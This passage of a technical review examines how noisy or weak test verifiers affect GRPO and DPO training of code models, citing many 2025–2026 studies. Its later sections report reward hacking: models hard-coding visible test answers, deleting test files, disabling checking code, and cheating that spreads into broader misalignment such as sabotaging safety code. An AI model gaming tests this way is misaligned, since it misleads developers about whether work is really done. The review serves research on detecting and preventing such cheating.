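The scores change direction where the theory predicts. But training stopped after two passes through the data, while the noisy runs were still behind, so the experiment can't show that they would eventually catch up. The collapse at J = −0.1 is also surprisingly large for a verifier only slightly worse than chance. Rad and colleagues suggest that a worsening model may write longer responses, which get no reward if they exceed the length limit, so that J falls further.

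The same threshold applies to pairs. If c is the share of programs that are correct and q the share that pass, then

share in the right order − share reversed = c(1 − c)J / ( q(1 − q) )

This is positive whenever J is. But two verifiers with the same J can produce very different pairs. At J = 0.3, with 30 percent of programs correct, a verifier that makes only false negatives would put 77 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 38 percent for one that makes only false positives. In the experiment, however, false positives lowered performance by only 1.4 points more than false negatives did at the same J.

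Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compare errors with different structures. They trained models by GRPO on 374 MBPP problems with three tests each, using the pass rate as the reward. Each kind of noise flipped test results with 10 percent probability, but the kinds differed in which results flipped together. The table gives the average percentage of tests passed on 90 validation problems at the last evaluation they compared.

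| Results reversed together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (no noise) | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Every result for all 16 rollouts | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test's result for all 16 rollouts | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| Every result for one rollout | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| One test's result for one rollout | 85.2 | 86.4 |

Reversing whole groups did no visible damage at low rates. If a share p of groups is reversed, the average update for a given group is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, so it still points the right way when p is below one half. For Qwen3 8B, the average over two late evaluations stayed within 1 point of the noise-free result up to p = 0.2 and was 2 points lower at 0.3. The best scores reached during training were 8 points lower at 0.4 and 30 points lower at 0.5. The smallest losses are within the uncertainty, since the 95 percent interval at 0.2 runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

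Flaky tests rarely reverse a whole group, though. They are more likely to affect one test or one rollout, and errors in single rollouts did more harm in this experiment. Most of the entries for noise within a group are based on only one or two runs. The all-tests rule might also be more sensitive to noise than the pass rate. If each of three results independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, a correct program passes all three only 73 percent of the time, while its average pass rate is 90 percent.

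Li, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of noise on software agents, which few studies have done. Their method returns an agent to an earlier decision, tries another action and compares the final test results. To add noise, they replaced the output of some replayed steps with output from earlier reruns. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved fell from 36.2 percent without added noise to 35.6 percent with 5 percent of steps affected and 34.8 percent with 10 percent affected. The larger drop amounts to seven of the 500 tasks, and each setting had only one training run.

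Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the structure of verifier errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, but they also lower final accuracy when training time is limited or a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Some models tolerate more noise than others. In one mathematics study they cite, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 percent on a benchmark after training with the rewards reversed for 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.9 percent without noise, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent. Qwen models may be unusually tolerant of noise, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same benchmark from purely random rewards. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

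### Why a fixed set of pairs keeps its errors

GRPO samples new programs and reruns the tests each time it returns to a problem, so a random error on one visit is unlikely to recur on the next. The MBPP experiment ran 260 rounds of 48 problems, or about 33 visits per problem. With 20 percent of groups reversed, fewer than one problem in 10,000 would be reversed on most of its visits. If a developer instead labels the same problems once for DPO and a fifth of the labels are reversed, the model sees the same errors each time it trains on those problems.

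The DPO loss makes labelling errors more harmful as the model learns from the correctly labelled pairs. Suppose the model has correctly learned to favor one kind of program, by an implicit reward difference of 2. A correctly labelled pair then has a weight of σ(−2), or 0.12, in the gradient, while a reversed pair has a weight of σ(2), or 0.88, which is about seven times as much.

Errors can still cancel across problems. If hundreds of problems require removing duplicates, most of their pairs will favor programs that do it, and a few bad labels won't matter much. The risk is greater for skills that only a few problems require. Making more pairs from the same labels doesn't help. If three of eight programs pass but one of the three is incorrect, that program is the chosen one in 5 of the 15 possible pairs. Rerunning the tests or sampling new programs between training rounds adds new evidence.

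CodeDPO's experiment with randomly labeled pairs is consistent with this account. Training Phi-2 with DPO on those pairs cut its HumanEval score by more than half, whereas random labels (J = 0) left pass@1 almost unchanged in Rad and colleagues' GRPO runs. The two experiments used different models, data and training settings, so fixed labels may explain only part of the difference.

### Adjusting the DPO loss for reversed labels

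If a developer knows that a share ε of pairs is reversed, one remedy is label smoothing, which treats each label as only probably right. With d for the chosen program's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, the loss becomes

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d)

Plain DPO always rewards a larger d. The smoothed loss is lowest when σ(d) = 1 − ε, which for ε = 0.1 means d = 2.2, and beyond that point it pushes back. This limits how strongly the model can commit to any one pair, including a bad one. A second version corrects the average:

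L = [ −(1 − ε) log σ(d) + ε log σ(−d) ] / (1 − 2ε)

If the reversals are random and ε is known, the expected value of this loss equals the DPO loss on correct labels. Dividing by 1 − 2ε makes individual updates less stable as ε approaches one half.

Both formulas assume that every pair has a true order that the label may have reversed. In the starting example, the label is reversed in only 0.5 percent of pairs, while 19 percent contain two wrong programs and so have no correct order. Smoothing weakens the training signal from these pairs, but it weakens the signal from good pairs just as much. Stricter checks on the chosen program would remove many of the pairs in which both programs are wrong.

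The reinforcement learning results that Gupta and Joshi review are another reason to expect only modest gains from correcting for label errors. In one study with real verifiers, corrections based on known error rates added 1.2 to 2.8 points. In another, a correction failed even with the true error rates, because the wrong labels matched the model's own mistakes. Test suites can produce the same kind of error, since they may never check for a mistake that the model often makes.

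## Does training reinforce wrong programs that weak tests accept?

A wrong program such as B, whose mistake no test covers, passes on every run. This affects training differently from random noise, even at the same error rate. Suppose a model writes ten wrong programs for a problem, including B, each equally often. One verifier passes any wrong program 10 percent of the time, at random. Another always passes B and always fails the other nine. Both start with a false-positive rate of 10 percent. With the random verifier, every wrong program gets the same average reward, so the reward doesn't favor any of them over the others. With the second verifier, B gets as much reward as a correct program. If training makes B half of all the wrong programs, the second verifier's false-positive rate rises to 50 percent. Rad and colleagues predict that noise only slows learning, but their prediction is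 for random errors and may not hold here.

### How often weak tests accept wrong programs

For software agents, the answer depends heavily on what an audit counts. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 try to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the reported fault. The 49 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened part of SWE-bench. Rajan ran each passing patch and the project's real fix on the same inputs and counted a task only if the results differed. By this count, the tests for 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4 percent) accepted a wrong patch. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the patches, the share averaged 57.8 percent over three runs.

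A patch that behaves differently from the real fix may still be valid. Counting only differences on inputs the bug report describes lowers the two rates to 8.2 and 21.8 percent. In R2E-Gym, a training set, the tests for 2 to 4 of 16 tasks accept a wrong patch. Some papers still quote 25 to 28.5 percent from an earlier version of the audit, but Rajan has since found that on three of the 14 SWE-bench tasks flagged in that version, the only "exploits" that passed were the correct fix.

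Those rates show whether a determined attacker can find a wrong program that passes the tests, but not how often a model writes one by accident. Rajan also checked patches that other developers had kept as training data because they passed the tests. Of 873 such patches from SWE-smith, a set of agent attempts, 19.4 percent gave a different result from the real fix on an input described in the bug report. A language model reviewed those cases, without human labels, and judged 6.9 percent of the 873 to be wrong fixes. By the same method, the figure was 5.4 percent for R2E-Gym's training data and 2.3 percent for a newer collection, Open-SWE-Traces.

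Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found far more false positives in SWE-Gym. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, they sampled eight patches per task from Qwen3.5-9B and examined the 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests. They counted a patch as a false positive only if two language models judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that worked both before and after the real fix. They classified 26.1 percent as false positives and left another 37.3 percent undetermined. Two of the researchers then judged 15 of the false positives by hand, and one found 10 wrong while the other found 12. The true rate could therefore be lower, but it could also be higher because the rule misses incomplete fixes that break nothing. False positives made up 19 to 36 percent of passing patches at every difficulty level, so dropping easy or hard tasks would not remove them.

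Benchmark tests also accept wrong programs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite SWE-ABS, a project whose stronger tests reject a fifth of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that when the maintainers of another benchmark of agent tasks ran an automated audit, it flagged 387 of 731 tasks for revision, for problems that included weak tests. According to Rajan, the maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours on repairs, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 still found a way to pass 23 of 100 sampled tasks without a correct solution.

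### Training on weak and strong tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) is the most direct test of what weak suites do to a model. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP problems, in two arms that differed only in the tests that set the reward. One arm used MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, and the other used only the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per problem. Each arm had five runs of 400 steps, with eight rollouts per group. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main questions and criteria before seeing the results.

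Zhang then scored both arms with the extra tests on 292 other problems, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+. The arm trained on strong tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 95 percent upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. That bound is well below the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Rewards on the training problems were 8.37 points higher with the weak tests, but there was no visible corresponding difference on the new problems.

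The bound is less reassuring because both arms improved by only about 2 points overall (2.3 to 2.9 on the new MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+). A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. The experiment makes a large loss unlikely, but it can't reliably detect a gap between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

A low-compute check before training predicted where the weak tests would reward wrong programs. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. Across problems, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among programs rewarded during training. On problems where the check found any such failures, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1 percent on the rest.

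Some of these "false positives" were correct programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 of them under written rules and judged 47.6 percent to be truly wrong, with a 95 percent interval of 36.4 to 60.5. The rest were flagged for other reasons, such as an extra test that rejected correct code, an input that broke the problem's own rules or a time limit. The estimate fell from 68.8 percent as Zhang refined the rules. Since about 15 percent of rewarded programs were false positives, a fairly small share of rewarded programs, about 7 percent, were truly wrong.

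### Selection or learning?

Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected errors the model already made, rather than teaching it to exploit the tests. The share of false positives among rewarded programs did not clearly grow, at 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last. For 11 recurring errors, Zhang sampled the untrained models and kept only programs that passed the weak tests and failed the strong ones. For 9 of the 11 errors (7 under another way of averaging), the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as after training. On the problem that produced false positives most persistently, all 55 programs judged truly wrong were different from one another, so the model had not settled on one way of exploiting the tests.

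GRPO gives a false positive (a wrong program that passes the tests) no more credit than a correct program in the same group, so false positives don't automatically become more common. When every passing program in a group is wrong, training pushes only towards false positives. This happened in 11.9 percent of groups that had at least one pass.

Training did not favor false positives, the wrong programs that pass the tests, over correct programs. However, false positives must have become more common, because their share of passing programs stayed constant while passing programs became more common overall.

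Two other small models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, gave similar results on the training problems. Zhang also ran both for 800 steps and saw no growth. This is fairly strong evidence against growth for DeepSeek-Coder, but the Llama runs had a roughly 63 percent chance of missing a rise of about four points.

The design can't show what happens with larger models, longer programs or much longer training. It also leaves open whether weak tests hurt performance on some problems in a way that doesn't show up in the average. On the 47 new MBPP problems whose original tests were leaky, the arm trained on strong tests scored 1.6 points higher, but most of that difference came from five problems, and DeepSeek-Coder showed the opposite pattern. Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, so it only suggests a question for further work.

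### When false positives do cause collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found much worse effects when they deliberately made a verifier accept certain wrong answers. They trained two models with a variant of GRPO on sums of long decimal numbers, where a computer can always tell whether an answer is right. The table shows pass@1 on new sums after training, in percent.

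| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| A random half | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Those within 10 percent of the right answer | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Those containing the word "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Those containing the word "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors, even at the very high rate of one half, lowered scores by only a few points, while systematic errors lowered them far more. When the verifier accepted near misses, the models learned to produce them, and by about step 50 nearly every answer earned the reward. Learning then stalled because GRPO relies on differences in reward between answers. When the verifier rewarded the word "Certainly", the models added it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but the reward no longer depended on being right. When it rewarded "python", they wrote Python-like code, made up its output and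 lost the ability to add.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t, such as a phrase that makes the verifier accept an answer:

C(t) = average of A\*(y) over all sampled answers y that contain t

Here A\*(y) is the advantage that answer y would get from a perfect verifier. C(t) is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest, and negative if they tend to be worse. The researchers trained one model for each of 51 three-word trigger phrases. Common phrases with a negative C(t) tended to cause collapse, and common ones with a positive C(t) caused a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative C(t) usually died out and did little harm, but rare ones with a positive C(t) could still spread and cause a plateau.

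The starting error rate did not reliably predict the outcome. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer lowers that rate but did more damage than accepting them on both sides, probably because it pushed the models to guess consistently too high or too low. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it.

### How both results can hold

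In the arithmetic experiments, one trick worked on every problem, whereas a gap in an MBPP test suite usually helps wrong programs pass only on that problem. For example, a program that fails to remove duplicates earns the reward only when no test contains a repeated value. Across the whole training set, this mistake is therefore rewarded only some of the time, even though each suite gives the same result on every run.

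Wrongly accepting a program is probably much less harmful when the model can't reliably trigger the error. When Egashira and colleagues made the "python" error work only half the time, the model stopped exploiting it and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Correct answers then received a reward of 1 every time, while wrong answers with the trigger averaged 0.5, so correct answers again had the higher reward. Gupta and Joshi's review reconciles the two studies in a similar way. It found that errors a model can learn to trigger led to plateaus or collapse, while errors tied to particular inputs lowered accuracy gradually or had a limited effect.

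How common the error is at the start also matters, and a toy model shows why. Suppose every program has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Write p(A) and p(B) for the probabilities of the correct program and the false positive, and r̄ for the average reward. Following the gradient of the average reward raises A's score at a rate p(A)(1 − r̄) and B's at a rate p(B)(1 − r̄), so

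rate of change of log( p(A) / p(B) ) = ( p(A) − p(B) )(1 − r̄)

Although both programs earn the same reward, training widens the lead of whichever one the model already writes more often. If the model writes A 40 percent of the time and B 10 percent, A's lead grows. Real models share parameters across programs, so what they learn on one problem also affects others. Most of Zhang's training problems also had no detectable leak.

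This explanation fits both results, but neither study tested it. It implies that weak suites do more harm when they all miss the same cases. If no suite in a dataset contains repeated values or very large inputs, training rewards ignoring those cases on every problem, much as it rewarded the arithmetic tricks.

### Do stronger tests train better models?

Besides Zhang's experiment, two studies of software agents from late 2026 tested this, with different results. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B by GRPO on 512 checked SWE-Gym tasks, three times with the existing tests and three times with extra tests on 143 of the tasks. The extra tests caught about a quarter of the false positives. Training with them lowered the reward on those 143 tasks by about 13 points, but rescoring patches from the models trained without them lowered it by about as much, so the models trained with the extra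 tests had barely adapted to them. Adding the tests changed scores by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, well within the variation between runs. Those benchmarks also accept some wrong patches, so they can't show whether a model writes fewer of them.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Arctic-SWE* that the tests for 5,351 of 17,861 tasks (30 percent) gave full reward to a plausible wrong patch. They strengthened the tests for most of these and trained Qwen3.5-4B on the same 4,889 tasks with either the old or the new tests. The model trained with the new tests solved 59.1 percent of a 483-task subset of SWE-bench Verified at step 200, while the one trained with the old tests reached at most 55.5 percent by step 350. The difference is about 17 tasks, and most comparisons in the paper use a single run.

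The effect may have been larger in this experiment because every task had stronger tests, compared with about a quarter in the other experiment. The training procedure may also have contributed, because it permanently removed any task on which all eight attempts passed. By step 250, it had removed 40.9 percent of tasks under the old tests and 29.0 percent under the new ones. Some of the additional tasks removed under the old tests were presumably ones the model had only appeared to solve. A DPO pipeline that drops ties can lose such tasks in the same way.

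Results on programming contests also favor stronger tests. *CodeContests+* (2025) reports that better tests improved a 32-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench results. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026), adding tests that expose faulty programs and selecting varied tests each raised Qwen3-32B's LiveCodeBench score by about 1.5 percent. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) found larger and more lasting gains on medium and hard problems, but it chose the training problems separately for each test suite and changed the software that ran the programs. None of these results isolates the effect of accepting wrong programs, since a better suite can also reject fewer correct ones.

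Correcting the labels of wrongly rejected programs may matter more than correcting those of wrongly accepted ones. In the SWE-Gym audit, 55 percent of the tasks that Zhang, Xu and colleagues could judge had a test that rejected some correct fix. In one task, the report described a change to one function, but a test also required the change in a second function. Of 40 attempts, 30 made the requested change and received no reward, while the only rewarded attempt also changed the second function. A preference pair that ranked the rewarded attempt above one of those 30 would favor doing more than the user asked.

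In a sample of the original tasks, 74 percent of those the model never solved had such a test, compared with 20 percent of those it sometimes solved. Sampling more attempts on a problem where every attempt fails will therefore often be wasteful. After the researchers repaired or removed the tasks with such tests, models trained on a set of the same size and difficulty scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, averaged over three runs. Simply replacing the never-solved tasks did not raise the average score.

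New tests can also introduce this error. Rajan had a language model write tests to block known wrong patches, and 61.9 percent of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the project's real fix. A language model's judgments of whether a test blocked a wrong patch were also wrong in about half of the cases Rajan could check. Running each new test on both the wrong patch and the real fix is more reliable. Even after automatic filtering, about 10 percent of the accepted tests in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* were invalid.

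### What follows for preference pairs

No published experiment appears to have repeated Zhang's comparison using DPO, so the effect on pair training must be inferred from how pipelines build the pairs. Suppose that, for one problem, *a* correct programs pass, *b* wrong programs pass and *f* programs fail. Keeping every pair gives (*a* + *b*)*f* pairs, and the chosen program is wrong in *bf* of them. If only one random pair is kept, its chosen program is wrong with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*). The expected share of bad pairs is the same either way, but keeping every pair gives problems with more pairs more weight in the dataset.

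Suppose a hard problem has sound tests, which one correct program passes and seven programs fail, and another problem has weak tests, which four wrong programs pass and four fail. Pairing every passing program with every failing one for the same problem gives 7 pairs in which the preferred program is correct and 16 in which it is wrong, so about 70 percent of the pairs are bad. If all four wrong programs that pass omit the same step, the preferred program omits that step in all 16 bad pairs. Keeping only one pair per problem lowers the bad share to 50 percent.

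Limiting each problem to one pair does not always reduce the share of bad pairs. Suppose one problem has sound tests, which four programs pass and four fail, and another has weak tests, which seven wrong programs pass and one fails. Keeping every pair gives 16 good pairs and 7 bad ones, so 30 percent are bad. Keeping one pair per problem gives one good pair and one bad one, so 50 percent are bad. The limit also makes the data depend more on chance. If three correct programs and one false positive pass a problem's tests, a single randomly chosen pair has a 25 percent chance of favoring the false positive.

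Removing duplicate programs reduces this problem only when the wrong programs are identical, and the 55 wrong programs in Zhang's largest recurring case were all different. Picking more carefully among the passing programs often can't help either, because none of them is correct. On problems where every passing program in the initial check was wrong, only 14.9 percent of groups with both passing and failing programs included a correct program that passed.

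A fixed dataset keeps a false positive from spreading as it can in GRPO, unless developers sample new programs between rounds and use the same tests. Since developers label the pairs before training, they can also use slower checks than a reinforcement learning run allows. They could run a stricter suite only on candidates for the chosen half, so that an invalid extra test would exclude a good program but not label it as rejected. Fixing a few suites could also prevent many false positives. In Zhang's main experiment, 18 of the 250 problems produced about half of all the false positives, though some of those came from faults in the extra tests.

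## When do models learn to cheat the tests?

Most of the false positives so far were accidental, such as program B's missing step. A model can also write a program specifically to pass the tests, by storing expected answers, adding a special case for an input it has seen in a test, or changing the files that do the checking. Copying expected answers works on every problem whose tests the model can see. Egashira and colleagues found experimentally that such general tricks can do far more damage than random errors.

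The main experiments on cheating use SFT or reinforcement learning, and the one that uses DPO trains on chat preferences. None of them trains on pairs built from test results, so applying their findings to such pairs takes some inference.

### Telling a cheat from a mistake

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) defines hard-coding as taking a program's output from the test cases instead of computing it. Under this definition, a placeholder that returns a fixed guess is wrong but not hard-coded, unless the guess is the expected answer to a shown test. A program can also handle small inputs separately if doing so is part of a real algorithm.

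*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each kind. One model was asked to complete a function called `sum_squares`, which takes a list of numbers. It wrote a program that recognizes the two lists in the visible tests, returns their answers, and returns 0 for anything else. On another problem, the same model sorted a list and lowered each element that was too far above the one before it, but didn't make the first element 1, as the problem required. Both programs pass the visible tests and fail on other inputs, so test results alone can't distinguish them, but the paper counts only the first as cheating.

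Changes to test files are also ambiguous evidence of cheating. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating by coding models, Google's Gemini deleted the test file five times, but always after the tests had run correctly. Another time it removed the time limit from the file, which counts as cheating under the benchmark's rules.

A wrong test can make cheating the only way to pass. *EvilGenie* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 added special logic to satisfy tests whose expected answers were wrong. Suppose the suite for the second-largest-value task incorrectly lists 3 as the expected answer for `[3,3,1]`. The correct program A fails. A copy of A that returns 3 for that one input passes every test, so the copy is preferred to A under the all-tests rule. The two programs differ only in that special case, so the pair gives the model a very clear signal to cheat.

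### How a few cheats in the data can spread

*Countdown-Code* asks a model to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives one file for its answer and another with the code that checks it, and returns both. The training reward depends almost entirely on whether the check passes, so the model can earn it by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. The researchers also check each answer against the original puzzle, so they know exactly which passing answers came from cheating.

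Eight open models of three to eight billion parameters were trained with GRPO. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle.

They then added a round of SFT before the reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2 percent of these, or some 190, were cheats that o4-mini had written when it could not find a solution. After SFT the models still almost never cheated. But once GRPO began, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to cheat when trained without SFT, learned to cheat on more than 96 percent of puzzles in the final evaluation. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent.

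The demonstrations may also have taught a particular way of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with SFT first, almost always disabled the checking code. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the SFT set at 2,000 solutions and made 5, 10 or 20 percent of them cheats. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80 percent of the time at all three levels. The 5 percent set contained 100 cheats, fewer than the 190 or so in the larger set, after which this model had cheated less than 20 percent of the time. The share of cheats therefore seems to matter more than their number. With the 5 percent set, Qwen2.5-3B ended up cheating about 19 percent of the time, well below the 60 percent it reached with no SFT. Mostly honest demonstrations may make a model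 less likely to learn a trick it would otherwise find by itself.

### From demonstrations to pairs

A pair pipeline also finds its chosen programs by keeping only the solutions that pass a check, so a program that cheats the check can be labelled chosen. That program then serves as a demonstration as well as a preference, because the DPO update contains the term ∇ log π(y⁺|x), the direction in which SFT on the program would move the model. The update also lowers the probability of the rejected program, which may be an honest attempt. Adding an SFT term to the loss trains the model more strongly to imitate the cheating program.

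Building pairs can also concentrate the cheats. Suppose a developer samples eight rollouts for each of 1,000 problems and keeps at most one pair per problem:

- On 600 easy problems, every rollout passes honestly, so there are no pairs.
- On 300 problems, four rollouts pass honestly and four fail, which gives 300 honest pairs.
- On 100 hard problems, no honest attempt passes, but each rollout has a 5 percent chance of being a successful cheat. About 34 of these problems produce at least one cheat, and each gives a pair that prefers a cheat to an honest failure.

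Cheats make up 0.7 percent of passing programs (40 of 6,040) but are the chosen program in 10 percent of the pairs (34 of 334). These numbers are invented, but cheats are overrepresented among the chosen programs whenever a model cheats mainly on problems it can't solve and the pipeline drops ties.

A single round of DPO on such pairs might do little visible harm, just as SFT alone left cheating near zero in *Countdown-Code*. The damage could appear later if the developer continues with reinforcement learning. Zhang found that false positives did not become a larger share of rewarded programs, but this is only mildly reassuring because the finding concerned ordinary errors that small models already made.

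### Does cheating carry over to other tasks?

Khalifa and colleagues tested three of the puzzle-trained models on HumanEval and LeetCode problems, showing them up to three tests for each problem and hiding the rest. A language model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each program cheated. The researchers report cheats as a share of the programs that passed the visible tests.

On HumanEval, this share rose from 4 percent before any training to 41 percent after SFT and reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3 percent after SFT to 17 percent after reinforcement learning. On LeetCode, the final shares for the three models were 10, 14 and 10 percent. The models had learned to tamper with files on the puzzles, but on these benchmarks they hard-coded answers to visible tests, so something broader than file tampering carried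 over.

The share can also rise because a model writes fewer honest programs that pass. That alone is unlikely to explain the results, because if the number of cheats stayed the same, honest passes would have to fall by a factor of about 20 for the share to go from 3 to 38 percent. The judge is imperfect, but its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 75 to 97 percent of programs. A more serious limitation is that the HumanEval prompt used the same two-file format as the puzzles and stated that only passing the tests counted. Models might cheat less often when given an ordinary request for code.

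Other work links learned cheating to misbehaviour outside coding. Khalifa and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which versions of Anthropic's Claude learned to cheat on coding tasks. The models later pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) adds that the training used coding environments from a production pipeline. It also describes an experiment where GPT-4.1 became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on examples of cheating, even though the researchers had removed anything harmful from the examples. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models trained to cheat showed more misaligned behaviour than other models on most of ten measures.

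These results come from SFT and reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether a few cheats among preference pairs would have a similar effect. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* summarizes a comparison in which GRPO with a language model as grader produced stronger misalignment than SFT on the same number of samples, so the training method seems to matter as well as the examples.

### Asking for the cheat during training

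If a developer can't remove cheating solutions from the training data, one remedy is to ask for them in the training prompts. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used SFT to train Qwen2-7B, a base model, on MBPP problems whose solutions returned the answer to the one visible test. In some runs, they added an instruction to the training prompts, such as one to write code that works only on the provided test. They left the instruction out when they evaluated the model.

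Training with the instruction made the model hard-code less and solve more problems than training without it. With two of the four instructions the researchers tried, the model solved more problems than before training, although every training example was a cheat. The researchers suggest that it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, worked much worse, and so did asking for a general solution only at evaluation. The researchers counted a program as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed either of two hidden ones, so their measure also includes honest mistakes.

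They explain the effect with a simple formula. Let a be the rate of hard-coding in the training data and b the rate at which the untrained model hard-codes when told to. Training with the instruction then changes the rate without it by about

k(a − b)

where k measures how well the change carries over from one prompt to the other. Suppose every training example is hard-coded, and the untrained model hard-codes 5 percent of the time normally and 80 percent of the time when told to. If k is 1, training with the instruction raises the normal rate by 20 points, to 25 percent. Training without it raises the rate to 100 percent.

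The formula doesn't fully explain the Qwen2 result. None of the instructions made the untrained model hard-code, so b was close to zero and the formula predicts little protection unless k is small. For another model, Mixtral, instructions that prompted more cheating before training tended to work better, with a correlation of 0.57.

In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on examples of low-stakes cheating with a prompt that described the model as malicious. The trained model still cheated on tasks like those in training, but it was much less likely to hard-code tests in new coding problems than a model trained without the prompt.

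The protection has drawbacks. Wichers and colleagues saw signs that it weakens with longer training, and one model, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated more when asked to and complied with more harmful requests. Both papers used supervised fine-tuning. *Countdown-Code* tried the method in reinforcement learning, where two models cheated almost every time with the instruction and hardly ever without it.

Using a prompt that asks for hard-coding with preference pairs raises another problem. Choosing a cheat over an honest failure fits the prompt, but choosing a correct program over a cheat contradicts it. The developer would therefore want the instruction only on pairs whose chosen program cheats. Finding those pairs requires a way to detect cheating, and a developer who had one could drop the pairs instead.

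### Does a stronger DPO penalty prevent later cheating?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that training with a higher β in DPO led to a larger gap between reward and real accuracy during later reinforcement learning, even though a higher β penalizes drift from the reference model more. They trained Qwen3-14B by DPO on general chat preferences with β at 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. They then used reinforcement learning to raise each model's score from a set of learned reward models, while tracking its accuracy on GSM8K math problems. They measured how far the reward score exceeded accuracy, with each scaled by its own starting value, and summed this gap over training. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, respectively.

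This is weak evidence that a high β in DPO causes later reward hacking. The strength of the drift penalty in the second stage also depended on β, so the experiment changed two things at once. With only three settings, the totals would come out in increasing order by chance one time in six. The gap in the low-β run also reaches about −3 million, which suggests that its starting accuracy was at or near zero and makes the totals hard to compare.

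In their explanation, Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the model's outputs less varied, but their proof implies the opposite, and the measured variety was almost the same at all three settings. A learned reward model also has different weaknesses from a test suite. The results give no good reason to raise or lower β when training on test-derived pairs.

### Hiding tests, removing cheats or rejecting them

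Hiding tests is the simplest defence, because a model can't copy answers it has never seen. In the second-largest-value example, the lookup table D ranked above the near-miss C because it passed four of the five tests and C passed three. If the model sees only the first two tests, D can store only those two answers, so it passes two tests and ranks below C.

Hidden tests still miss some cheats. In one set of ambiguous problems, *EvilGenie* found seven cases of cheating. Labelling by the visible tests would have accepted six of them, and adding the hidden tests would have cut that to two. The sample is very small, but it suggests that hidden tests help. The verifier also needs its own copy of the test files, which the model can't edit. Neither measure helps with B, which passes without having seen any test.

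Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies for cheats that get through, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model most prone to cheating in their study. All the remedies kept cheating below 20 percent, but their effects on honest puzzle solving differed widely.

| Remedy | Puzzles solved honestly |
|---|---|
| Remove all cheats before SFT | Rises to about 78% |
| Lower the reward for detected cheats | Recovers and keeps improving |
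| Ask for the cheat during training only | Drops early, then partly recovers |
| Tell the model not to tamper, mild wording | Levels off near 40% |
| Tell the model not to tamper, strict wording | Falls to zero |

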